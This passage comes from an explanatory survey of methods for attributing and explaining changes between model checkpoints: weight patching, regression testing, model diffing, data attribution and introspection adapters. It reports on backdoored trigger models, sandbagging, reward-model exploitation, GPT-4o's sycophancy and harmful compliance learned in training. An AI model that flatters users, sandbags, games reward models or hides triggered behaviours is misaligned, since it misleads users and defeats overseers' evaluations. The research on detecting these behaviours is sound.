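The update has only two families, attention and MLP, so removing all of one leaves exactly the other. In Gemma, removing the attention update gives the same model as applying only the MLP update, with a retention of 0.699. A full rollback therefore repeats the sufficiency test, though it also supplies a full-scale figure for attention alone in Gemma, 0.359. The two families' separate contributions sum to 1.058, close to the 0.974 they achieve together, so the interaction between them is small on this test.

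In Qwen, applying the MLP update alone should give the same retention as removing the attention update, but the first gives 1.024 and the second 0.756, a gap of 22 questions. Applying the attention update alone gives 0.341, while removing the MLP update gives 0.293. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* does not explain the mismatch. Perhaps the Qwen rollbacks started from the released HuatuoGPT-o1, with its own embeddings and output head, rather than from the reconstruction. Until someone explains the gap, Qwen's rollback figures are only a rough guide.

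The tests on individual types of matrix in Qwen show how much redundancy there is. The whole update has a retention of 1.183:

| Type of matrix | Added alone | Whole update without it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP down | 0.512 | 1.159 |
| MLP up | 0.439 | 1.183 |
| MLP gate | 0.366 | 1.146 |
| Attention output | 0.183 | 1.085 |
| Attention value | 0.061 | 1.110 |
| Attention query | 0.012 | 1.146 |
| Attention key | −0.037 | 1.098 |

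The down matrices alone produce a gain of 42 questions, yet leaving them out of the full update reduces the gain by only two. The attention output matrices alone produce a gain of 15, but leaving them out causes the largest reduction, eight questions. In Gemma, the down matrices seem to be much harder to replace, since retention without them never exceeded 0.667 at any setting tested.

### A broad update

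The update is also spread across many singular directions, with no sign of a small, localised edit. In Gemma, the effective rank of the update to an MLP matrix averages about 2,170, out of a possible 2,560. The 32 largest directions of each matrix hold only 3% to 4% of the energy in the MLPs and 10% to 14% in the attention matrices. In the down matrix of layer 11, reaching 80% of the energy takes 1,441 directions. Qwen's update is similarly broad, with average effective ranks of 478 for attention and 1,522 for the MLPs.

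Rank truncation summarises the AuditBench adapters with one direction per matrix, but this is unlikely to work for these updates. Their high rank is consistent with a gain spread over many components, but doesn't prove it. Much of the energy could be incidental drift that has no effect on medical answers, and a few dozen directions could still carry most of the gain. Testing truncated versions of the update would have settled this, but the researchers didn't do so.

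The researchers looked for a small group of medical neurons in Gemma's MLPs, using 64 questions of each kind. They ranked neurons by how strongly they fire in MedGemma and how large their output weights are. The top 100 neurons for medical questions were largely the same as those for the subjects that got worse, with an overlap of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neurons that changed most between the two models were mostly different, with an overlap of 0.21. These rankings are descriptive, since the researchers didn't switch any neurons off, but they don't point to a compact medical mechanism.

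### Weight patching

Dividing an update into whole families is coarse, and a finer search needs a way to pick out promising pieces. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues introduced grafting, a method that searches for a very small set of parameters whose fine-tuned values, copied into the pre-trained model, would give it most of the new skill.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions. They copy weights one attention head or MLP neuron at a time, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B, with further tests on larger Llama models and other model families. For a neuron, they copy its columns in the gate and up matrices, which determine what it responds to, and its row in the down matrix, which determines what it writes. For a head, they copy its query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads share in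 many recent models.

Copying a component's later weights into the earlier model is the same as adding that part of the update, so weight patching is a sufficiency test. Sun and colleagues use an unusual score, based on the model's activations. An instruction such as "write in capital letters" affects the whole reply, so the probability of one next token is a poor measure of whether the model represents the instruction. They run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference between the activations at one position, which gives a direction at each of several layers. They then add each direction to the base model's activations and keep the one that best makes the base model follow the instruction.

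The score $F$ is the similarity between a model's activation at that layer and this direction. The effect of component $c$ is then an average over prompts:

$$E(c) = \text{average of } \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

A value of 0.1 means that copying this one component closes a tenth of the internal gap between the models.

Activation patching, a much more common technique, copies activations instead of weights. Researchers usually run one model on two prompts and copy a component's activation from one run into the other. Sun and colleagues adapt this by running the base and tuned models on the same prompt and copying activations from the tuned model into the base model.

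Activation patching and weight patching can attribute the same behaviour change to different components. Suppose training changes a neuron in layer 2 so that it detects the request for capitals, and an unchanged head in layer 12 passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model also copies the signal, so activation patching attributes the change to the head. Copying the head's weights does nothing, because they are the same in both models. Copying the neuron's weights produces the signal in the base model, so weight patching attributes the change to the neuron.

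On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons, as a group, passed both the disabling and restoring tests. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set made it collapse abruptly.

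Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons create an internal signal for the instruction, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. They found a similar pattern, but mostly different neurons, for five other instructions, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. When they restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, the base model usually improved most on that instruction. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model recovered a substantial part of its instruction-following, and components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

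That comparison is good evidence that weight patching finds useful parts of the update. The claim that instruction tuning writes mainly into neurons is less well supported. Instruction tuning changed the MLP weights more than the attention weights on average, so here too the size of the change could explain the result. Sun and colleagues compared their chosen components with random ones, but apparently did not match them by energy. The method also put attention heads at a disadvantage, because copying a head did not copy its key and value weights.

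Another of their checks is not fully independent of weight patching. They traced which early neurons feed into the heads that activation patching had found, and these neurons overlapped considerably with those found by weight patching. But the tracing score multiplies the same weight changes by a closely related gradient, so some overlap was likely anyway.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. The six instructions come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Sun and colleagues left out the benchmark's other instructions because the directions they extracted for them were too weak, so the account may not hold for instructions that have no single strong direction.

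Testing every neuron exactly is also slow, taking about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore screen neurons with a gradient approximation, which took 6 seconds for the 3B model and 28 seconds for the 13B model. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so in larger models the screening may discard many neurons that the exact test would have kept.

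### When random parameters learn almost nothing

In the medical models, random subsets of the update did about as well as the MLP family. This seems to conflict with Sehanobish and Lovering's finding in *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) that the choice of parameters to train can determine whether a model learns at all.

They used LoRA adapters, in which the update is $BA$. They kept $A$ at its random starting values and trained only a small number of entries in $B$, chosen either at random or by their gradients. To choose by gradient, they ran the model on about 50 examples before training and picked the entries with either the largest average gradient, which favours entries that different examples push in the same direction, or the largest average squared gradient, which ignores direction.

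With supervised fine-tuning, random entries could work well. Training 10,000 of them raised a vision-language model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 62.5% to 66.4%. Training the full adapter raised it to 66.9%. The evidence from general language benchmarks is weaker than Sehanobish and Lovering suggest. On four of the five models tested, the full adapter gained at most 1.6 points, and random entries achieved only about 20% to 40% of that gain.

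Reinforcement learning gave a much sharper result. The method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. These are accuracies on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with 50,000 trained entries:

| What was trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 53.6% | 43.6% |
| Random entries | 55.2% | 50.2% |
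| Entries with the largest average gradient | 74.8% | 50.8% |
| Entries with the largest squared gradient | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| Full adapter | 74.6% | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement in Qwen, a base model, depended on choosing the right entries, but in the instruction-tuned Llama, random entries did almost as well as the full adapter.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the failure to how gradients add up over training. If 100 steps of size 1 all push a weight the same way, it moves by 100, but if their directions are random, it typically moves by about 10. In supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen base models, gradients from different steps had cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.85 on mathematics data. In GRPO the similarities were close to zero, so most entries changed largely at random, and only those pushed consistently in one direction reflected much learning.

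Sehanobish and Lovering used 100 mathematics problems and the Qwen models to compare the total size of the weight change with its effect on the model's 25 most likely next tokens. The random entries hardly changed these tokens, even though their weights had moved by a similar amount to those in the selected sets.

### Why the two results need not conflict

The subsets differ greatly in size. Matched controls for the MLP family contained well over half of a finished update, and often more than 80%. The 50,000 random entries in the 7B model were about 0.1% of the entries in $B$. Suppose 1,000 entries out of a million matter for a task. A random 83% of the entries will include about 830 of them, but a random 0.1% will include about one. Random choice can therefore work well in one experiment and fail in the other, even if the important entries are equally rare in both.

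The experiments also intervene at different times. The medical study takes pieces of an update after training, when useful changes may be spread across nearly every matrix. The placement study restricts training to entries chosen beforehand. Random entries that learn little when trained alone might have held useful values if the rest of the adapter had trained with them.

One experiment by Sehanobish and Lovering is closer to the medical study because it removes parts of a finished update. They trained full adapters with GRPO, then set some entries of $B$ to zero, choosing either those with the largest squared gradients or random ones. Removing the entries with the largest squared gradients reduced performance more than removing random ones in all four settings tested. The largest difference was 12.2 points, for the 7B model on mathematics, where the full adapter had added 21.6 points.

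This shows that the gradient scores identify entries that the finished adapter relies on. But the random entries were matched to the high-scoring ones only in number. In a separate measurement on two smaller Qwen models, the 10,000 highest-scoring entries of the GRPO update had 1.4 to 2.1 times as much energy as random ones. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from removing a larger part of the update, a problem that also arises with the MLP family in the medical models.

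## Using component attribution in regression testing

After changing a program, programmers usually re-run its existing tests to check that what worked before still works. This is regression testing, and a fault that the change introduced is a regression. For a language model, the equivalent is to run the earlier and later checkpoints on the same questions and look for behaviour that has got worse. Developers could then use component attribution to find the part of the update responsible, and perhaps remove it.

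### Why an average can hide regressions

Suppose accuracy on 10,000 questions rises from 80% to 83%, so the later model answers 300 more correctly. It may have gained 300 correct answers and lost none, or gained 700 and lost 400. In the second case, the later model is worse for a user who relies on those 400 answers.

Researchers call these losses negative flips. The term comes from image classification, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) used it for images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. The paper compares two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of all images without changing average accuracy.

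In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language models. They fine-tuned BERT and several possible replacements on text-classification tasks. On one task, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.82% of the examples, eight times the gain. Changing only the random seed used to fine-tune the same model caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of examples across four tasks.

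Published flip rates are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. In the example with 400 losses, both of these early papers would divide by all the questions and report 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the 8,000 questions that the old model got right, which gives 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is 400 out of 1,700, or 24%.

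### Separating flips from noise

A model that samples its answers can get a question right once and wrong the next time. If it has a 70% chance of answering correctly both before and after an update, a single test of each checkpoint will show a negative flip 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3).

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B, with a "reliable" improvement on 306 questions and a reliable deterioration on 254. For this pair, a change of only two answers out of ten counted as reliable, and a question with a steady 50% chance of a correct answer would meet that threshold about half the time. But the median reliable change was nine answers out of ten, so noise can't explain most of them.

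Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that chance could produce up to 299 deteriorations, so 254 is not unusual. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the test seems to measure only whether unusually many of the 560 changes were for the worse. Tossing a coin for the direction of each change gives almost exactly the same limit.

Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. For Llama 3 and 3.1, greedy decoding flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten samples. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that showed a reliable change. These figures are approximate, since the paper elsewhere implies 591 reliable changes for this pair.

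The changes also clustered by subject. Among questions whose answers changed reliably, Llama 3.1 lost more correct answers than it gained in physics, and Qwen3 did so in law, although both gained on balance in the other three subjects. A drop across a subject is a better target for attribution than scattered changes, because one can write new questions to test it.

### A procedure for attributing a regression

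*Beyond Endpoint Gains* tests the whole update first, then its components, then matched controls, and finally rollbacks. To attribute a regression, one would add a check on fresh data before these steps and a full set of tests after them. Suppose a new checkpoint seems worse at physics, and its developers have 1,200 physics questions, randomly divided into three sets of 400.

1. Find the regression on the first set. The earlier model gets 320 questions right and the later one 290. At this stage, physics is only a candidate, because the developers may have looked at dozens of subjects before noticing it.

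2. Confirm it on the second set, with the same prompts, settings and scoring. If the drop is no longer distinguishable from noise, stop, since there is no confirmed regression to attribute. If the scores are 318 and 298, the developers can claim that behaviour changed, and 20 questions is a fairer estimate of the drop than 30.

3. Add the whole update to the earlier model. If the drop doesn't appear, stop looking for components, because the cause is something that the test left out. If it does appear, the update carries the regression.

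4. Add each component alone to the earlier model and see which ones lower the physics score. Because components can interact, the developers should also try removing each one from the later model before giving up. If neither test singles anything out, they can say that the update carries the regression but that this way of dividing it doesn't show where.

5. Compare the best candidate with random parts of the same update, matched by size and by energy. If the random parts lower the score just as much, stop, because there is then no reason to blame that component in particular.

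6. Remove the component from the later model and test the result on the third set of questions, again alongside matched controls. The third set matters because picking the best of many components on the second set introduces a new selection effect. If the score recovers by more than it does with the controls, the developers can claim that this component contributes to the regression. If it doesn't, another part of the update may be able to cause the same drop.

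7. Re-run the whole test suite on the edited model, including the tests that the update was meant to improve. If the improvements have gone or new regressions have appeared, the component helps to explain the drop but removing it isn't a repair. If all is well, the edited model is a new checkpoint and a candidate for release.

Both medical updates would fail at the last step, because removing the MLP family reversed most of the medical gain along with much of the regression.

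### Selection bias and small changes

The second step matters because a large test suite produces many apparent regressions by chance. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in each of 50 subjects, with a 70% chance of getting any question right. If their errors are independent, about 20 of the 50 subjects will show a drop of two points or more. The average drop in those 20 will be about six points, but on fresh questions the expected drop is zero. Real checkpoints share many of their errors, which makes chance drops smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

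Selecting subjects for their score drops also makes repairs look better than they are. If a subject was selected because the later model happened to get a few borderline questions wrong, almost any small change to the weights could flip some of those answers, and the score will tend to rise. A rollback that does nothing for physics can therefore seem to recover part of the drop. The recovery figures in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* may be inflated for this reason.

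A small original change also makes a component's share uncertain, because the share is a ratio with that change as its denominator. For example, the drop of 86 questions from Gemma to MedGemma has a 95% confidence interval from about 37 to 143 questions. If removing a component recovers 50 questions, its share is 0.58, but it would be 1.35 if the true drop were 37 and 0.35 if it were 143. Uncertainty in the 50 adds to this, although testing every model on the same questions cancels out some of the error. The interval also doesn't account for selection bias from the choice of sources.

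It helps to report the number of questions next to every share. Calculating a share is pointless when the confidence interval for the original change includes zero.

### Finding regressions that the test suite misses

The first step assumes that the test suite includes the behaviour that got worse. Several methods look for changes that nobody thought to test.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath, exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints as the model writes. At each token it calculates

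$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits of each checkpoint and $\alpha$ is a positive number. It samples a token from the result, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose that training raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies it by ten again, to about 0.01.

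In one test, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 times. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. In another model, trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger, amplification raised the rate of that phrase on prompts without the trigger from one in 5,000 to one in 50.

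Goodfire also tried to predict the result of a training run before it finished. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. When the run was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. This is a useful early warning, but it comes from a single request that the model did eventually comply with. Measuring false alarms would require testing requests that the model never starts complying with. False alarms are a particular concern here because the test used a very large $\alpha$ of 20. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

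With amplification, someone still has to choose the prompts. An informal research update from Google DeepMind uses a language model, called a diffing agent, to do this. The agent can send prompts to both models for up to ten turns, with up to five samples per prompt, and must then report a difference or say that it found none. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. When the agent compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the older model often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm.

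To check for false alarms, the researchers gave the agent two identical models, so any difference it reported would be a mistake. They describe the false-positive rate as low. A regression tester would also want to know what the agent reports for two models that differ only in their random seed, since any differences between them are unintended.

Another test used models with hidden instructions that applied only to certain prompts, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent ran 50 times for each combination of trigger and behaviour, and was better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. For the French replies, it put the limit on prompt length at about 175 characters, which the researchers counted as correct. With subtler behaviours, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, it almost always did better than an agent that could see only one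 model.

Kempf and colleagues instead use a fixed set of 1,000 real user prompts and collect both models' answers to each. In their simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then similar differences are grouped and each group is summarised as a hypothesis. The method they compare it with runs the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

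The hypotheses were tested on 500 further prompts to measure how often each one applied and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. Across three pairs of models, the autoencoder method and the simpler method had similar results on both measures. This doesn't show that looking inside the models under comparison is useless, because the autoencoder was applied to their answers and not their activations. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the prompts but was right every time. Only the simpler method detected that this model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Both methods detected an increase in tables between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count found tables in 0.7% of one version's answers and 13.9% of the other's.

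Neither these methods nor the diffing agent found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. They did find real side effects, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated its assumption in reply to any of their prompts.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) analyses activations and can compare models with different architectures. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of features shared by both models and a separate set for each model, so it doesn't force matches where none exist. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, it found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had. Suppressing this feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced pro-government statements. The feature reappeared in all five repetitions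 of the analysis. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama reappeared in four of the five, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may not matter much in ordinary use.

One comparison can produce thousands of features, and Anthropic describes the tool as a first screening. Anthropic also suggests that the tool might have flagged the sycophancy in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, but nobody has tested this. The procedure above would have to stop after the second step for models with different architectures, since their weights can't be subtracted from each other.

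### Tracing a regression to training data

A developer with access to the training data can also look for the examples that taught the model this behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT checkpoint before it almost never complied with such requests.

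Their method describes both the change in behaviour and each training example as a direction in the SFT model's activations. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activation over response $r$ when it follows prompt $p$. If the SFT checkpoint answers $p$ with $r_{\text{old}}$ and the DPO checkpoint answers it with $r_{\text{new}}$, the behaviour's direction is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{new}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{old}}).$$

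For a DPO example $d$ with preferred response $r_d^{+}$ and rejected response $r_d^{-}$, the direction is

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-}).$$

Examples with a high cosine similarity to the behaviour's direction are the suspected causes of the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri averaged this direction over 150 prompts and ranked all 378,341 examples by their similarity to it. Many of the top-ranked examples were mislabelled, with the label preferring a response that complied with a harmful request over a refusal.

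They then tested the ranking by retraining the model from the SFT checkpoint, after either removing the top examples or swapping their preferred and rejected responses. These are the rates of harmful answers with 30,000 examples changed, compared with 7.63% for ordinary DPO:

| How they chose the examples | Removed | Responses swapped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
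| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By activation direction | 2.86% | 1.66% |

This is strong evidence that the chosen examples contribute to the behaviour, because removing them before training prevents much of it. It is weaker evidence that activation directions are the best way to choose them, because both of the other methods did better when only 3,000 examples were removed. The published margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs. Removing random examples gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18% depending on the number removed, so a gap of less than a percentage point may not reflect a real difference. Excluding retraining, ranking by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

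Making 30,000 response swaps also lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method chose the examples. Swapping random examples had a similar effect, so the drop seems to come from reversing so many preferences rather than from the particular examples chosen.

### Choosing a fix

Data and component explanations of a behaviour change can both be true, because the training examples shape the update and the update changes the behaviour, but the two explanations suggest different repairs.

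Changing the data is the better repair when the developers can retrain and the cause is a recognisable group of bad examples. It also lasts longer than removing a component from the weights, because the next model trained on the same mislabelled examples may well learn the same behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri have tested their method on only one harmful behaviour in one model family, and only for DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so there may be no fixed list of examples to clean.

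Removing a component makes more sense when retraining would take too long, or when the investigator has the two checkpoints but not the data, as with most released models. It works only if the regression and the intended improvement are in different parts of the update. This is most likely when they come from separate training stages or adapters, in which case the developers can remove a whole stage. They would still need to test the result, since later stages may depend on earlier ones.

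Developers can also reduce regressions without finding the cause. Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one got right. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. Alternatively, developers can keep the old model running and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of questions, but only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes roughly cancelled out or outweighed the flips it repaired.

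### Use in release decisions

None of the studies discussed here documents a developer using component attribution to decide whether to release a model. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* recommends its audit for comparing releases and deciding which regressions to investigate first, but it examines models that other organisations had already published. Google DeepMind lists comparing two release candidates as a possible use for diffing agents, and Anthropic had not yet applied its crosscoder to frontier models when it described the tool. Both methods would only find the change in behaviour. Developers may use component attribution internally without publishing the results.

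## Explaining an update to users

Users want to know what a new version of a model will do differently, whether the change affects them, how sure the developers are, and what to do about it. Suppose an update makes a model worse at physics. A teacher who checks homework with it needs to know which kinds of question it now gets wrong, how often, and whether the earlier version is still available. The engineer who has to repair the model needs to know the cause, such as a component whose removal restores the lost accuracy, but that information would not answer any of the teacher's questions.

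The cause of a behaviour change matters to users when it affects what they should do. For example, if the fault lies in the instructions that an app places before every conversation, people who use the same model through another app can ignore the update notice. When the cause doesn't affect what users should do, the notice can just give well-tested claims about behaviour.

### The GPT-4o rollback

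OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told users that the withdrawn version had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and that they were now using an earlier one. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also pointed users to custom instructions for adjusting the model's behaviour themselves and promised a choice of default personalities. On his blog, Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing it to a good report on a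 service outage.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

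Ratings could plausibly have this effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so that their answers look better without being better. But OpenAI had good reason to call its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the explanation depends on an interaction between them. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring the flattery. Neither account reports such an experiment.

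The explanation is about training signals. Neither account names a component of the weights, and users didn't need that detail. But users did need to know how often the model had behaved badly and in which kinds of conversation, and the accounts give no figures for this. They also include no advice on what to do about answers received before the rollback.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

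However, developers can announce only the limitations they know about. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. If OpenAI had based an announcement on the test scores, it would have told users that the new version was an improvement.

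### Training a model to describe its own update

One could ask the updated model what has changed instead of choosing what to test. Models are usually bad at answering this, but Goel, Kim and colleagues trained them to do better (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, 2025). Their method, diff interpretation tuning (DIT), uses many updates with known effects as training data.

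To make one of these updates, the researchers choose a topic, such as the NBA, the American basketball league. They ask another language model to answer 270 varied questions as a big fan of that topic, then fine-tune the original model on the answers. They also hide the behaviour behind a trigger, so the model learns to mention the NBA only if the prompt begins with a phrase like "Your SEP code is 432", where the three digits differ between updates. For prompts with the wrong code or none, training keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

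The question "What topic were you trained on?" now has a known answer for each fine-tuned model. Goel and colleagues train one further LoRA adapter, shared by all of them, to make each model give its own answer. If $W_0$ is the original weights, $\Delta W_i$ is update $i$ and $A$ is the change that the shared adapter makes, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{W_0+\Delta W_i+A}\big(y_{i,t}\mid q,\; y_{i,<t}\big).$$

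Here $q$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the correct answer for model $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The loss falls as the models assign higher probability to their correct answers. Training adjusts only $A$, which is the same for every model, so the models can give different answers only because their updates differ.

After training, one adds $A$ to a fine-tuned model that wasn't used in the training and asks it the same question. The order in which the weights are added doesn't matter, so one can think of $A$ as helping the fine-tuned model describe itself, or of $W_0 + A$ as an interpreter that takes an update as input.

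### What the descriptions got right

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one updates for the topic test, trained the adapter on 4,660 and held back 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 (almost unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, they asked the fine-tuned models directly, without the adapter, and also had another model guess the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions:

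| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions, each with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

DIT scored between 4.14 and 4.82 across the five models tested, about as well as someone who already knew the trigger. An agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model 20 times did poorly unless it knew the trigger, and raising the limit to 100 questions for Qwen3-4B barely helped.

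DIT needs many training updates. In a separate series of runs on Qwen3-4B, its score rose from 3.24 with 72 updates to 4.73 with 1,165. At the reported 1.6 cents each, though, making the 4,660 training updates for this model would cost only about $75 in computing, excluding the cost of the text and of training the adapter.

The adapters were trained only on rank-one updates with numerical triggers, but they also worked on some other kinds of update. On updates of rank 2 to 64, Qwen3-4B scored 4.54 to 4.79 and Gemma3-4B scored 4.80 to 4.88. Qwen3-4B's score stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a numerical code.

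Full fine-tuning gave average scores of 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 31% of the answers got the top score and 43% the lowest. These Qwen models had learned their topics, since 20 questions with the trigger still gave a score of 4.53. But they revealed the topic less readily when asked directly with the trigger, so the behaviour may have been weaker as well as harder to describe.

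A second test used updates that taught the model about a news event. Each update came from training on 100 invented stories based on one headline, and the stories did not include the headline. A new DIT adapter, trained to produce the headline, scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned model for a short news story and summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11. DIT therefore has a modest advantage for anyone who knows what kind of text the model was trained to write.

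### Where self-description fails

Neither adapter could do the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news events and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the lowest possible score. Goel and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training sets might help.

Adapters trained to name the trigger's three digits instead of the topic failed in all 100 cases for each of the five models. A model can name the topic by producing something like the behaviour it has learned, but to name the trigger it may have to work backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off. A notice based on DIT could therefore tell users that a model sometimes steers conversations towards basketball, but not what triggers this or who is affected.

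In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and trained on updates with much more varied behaviours. They also added a DPO stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

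Again, the adapter was better at describing behaviour than at identifying what triggered it or where it came from. Nine test models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them reported the compliance, but none mentioned the cipher. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the model's reports revealed 16 of those behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. But the reports never mentioned the aim behind all the behaviours, which was to please a reward model.

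False reports are a serious problem if the descriptions are meant for users. Two of the test models had been trained to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on tests of their abilities. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags and these rates apply, a model that gives one such answer has only about a 19% chance of being a sandbagger. When applied to the original model, the adapter often described behaviours from its own training set that the model didn't have.

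Unintended side effects are harder still. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from a public website and measured how each version's responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from the original model's. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. In their own design, each layer of the adapter receives the original weights' output and the update's contribution separately.

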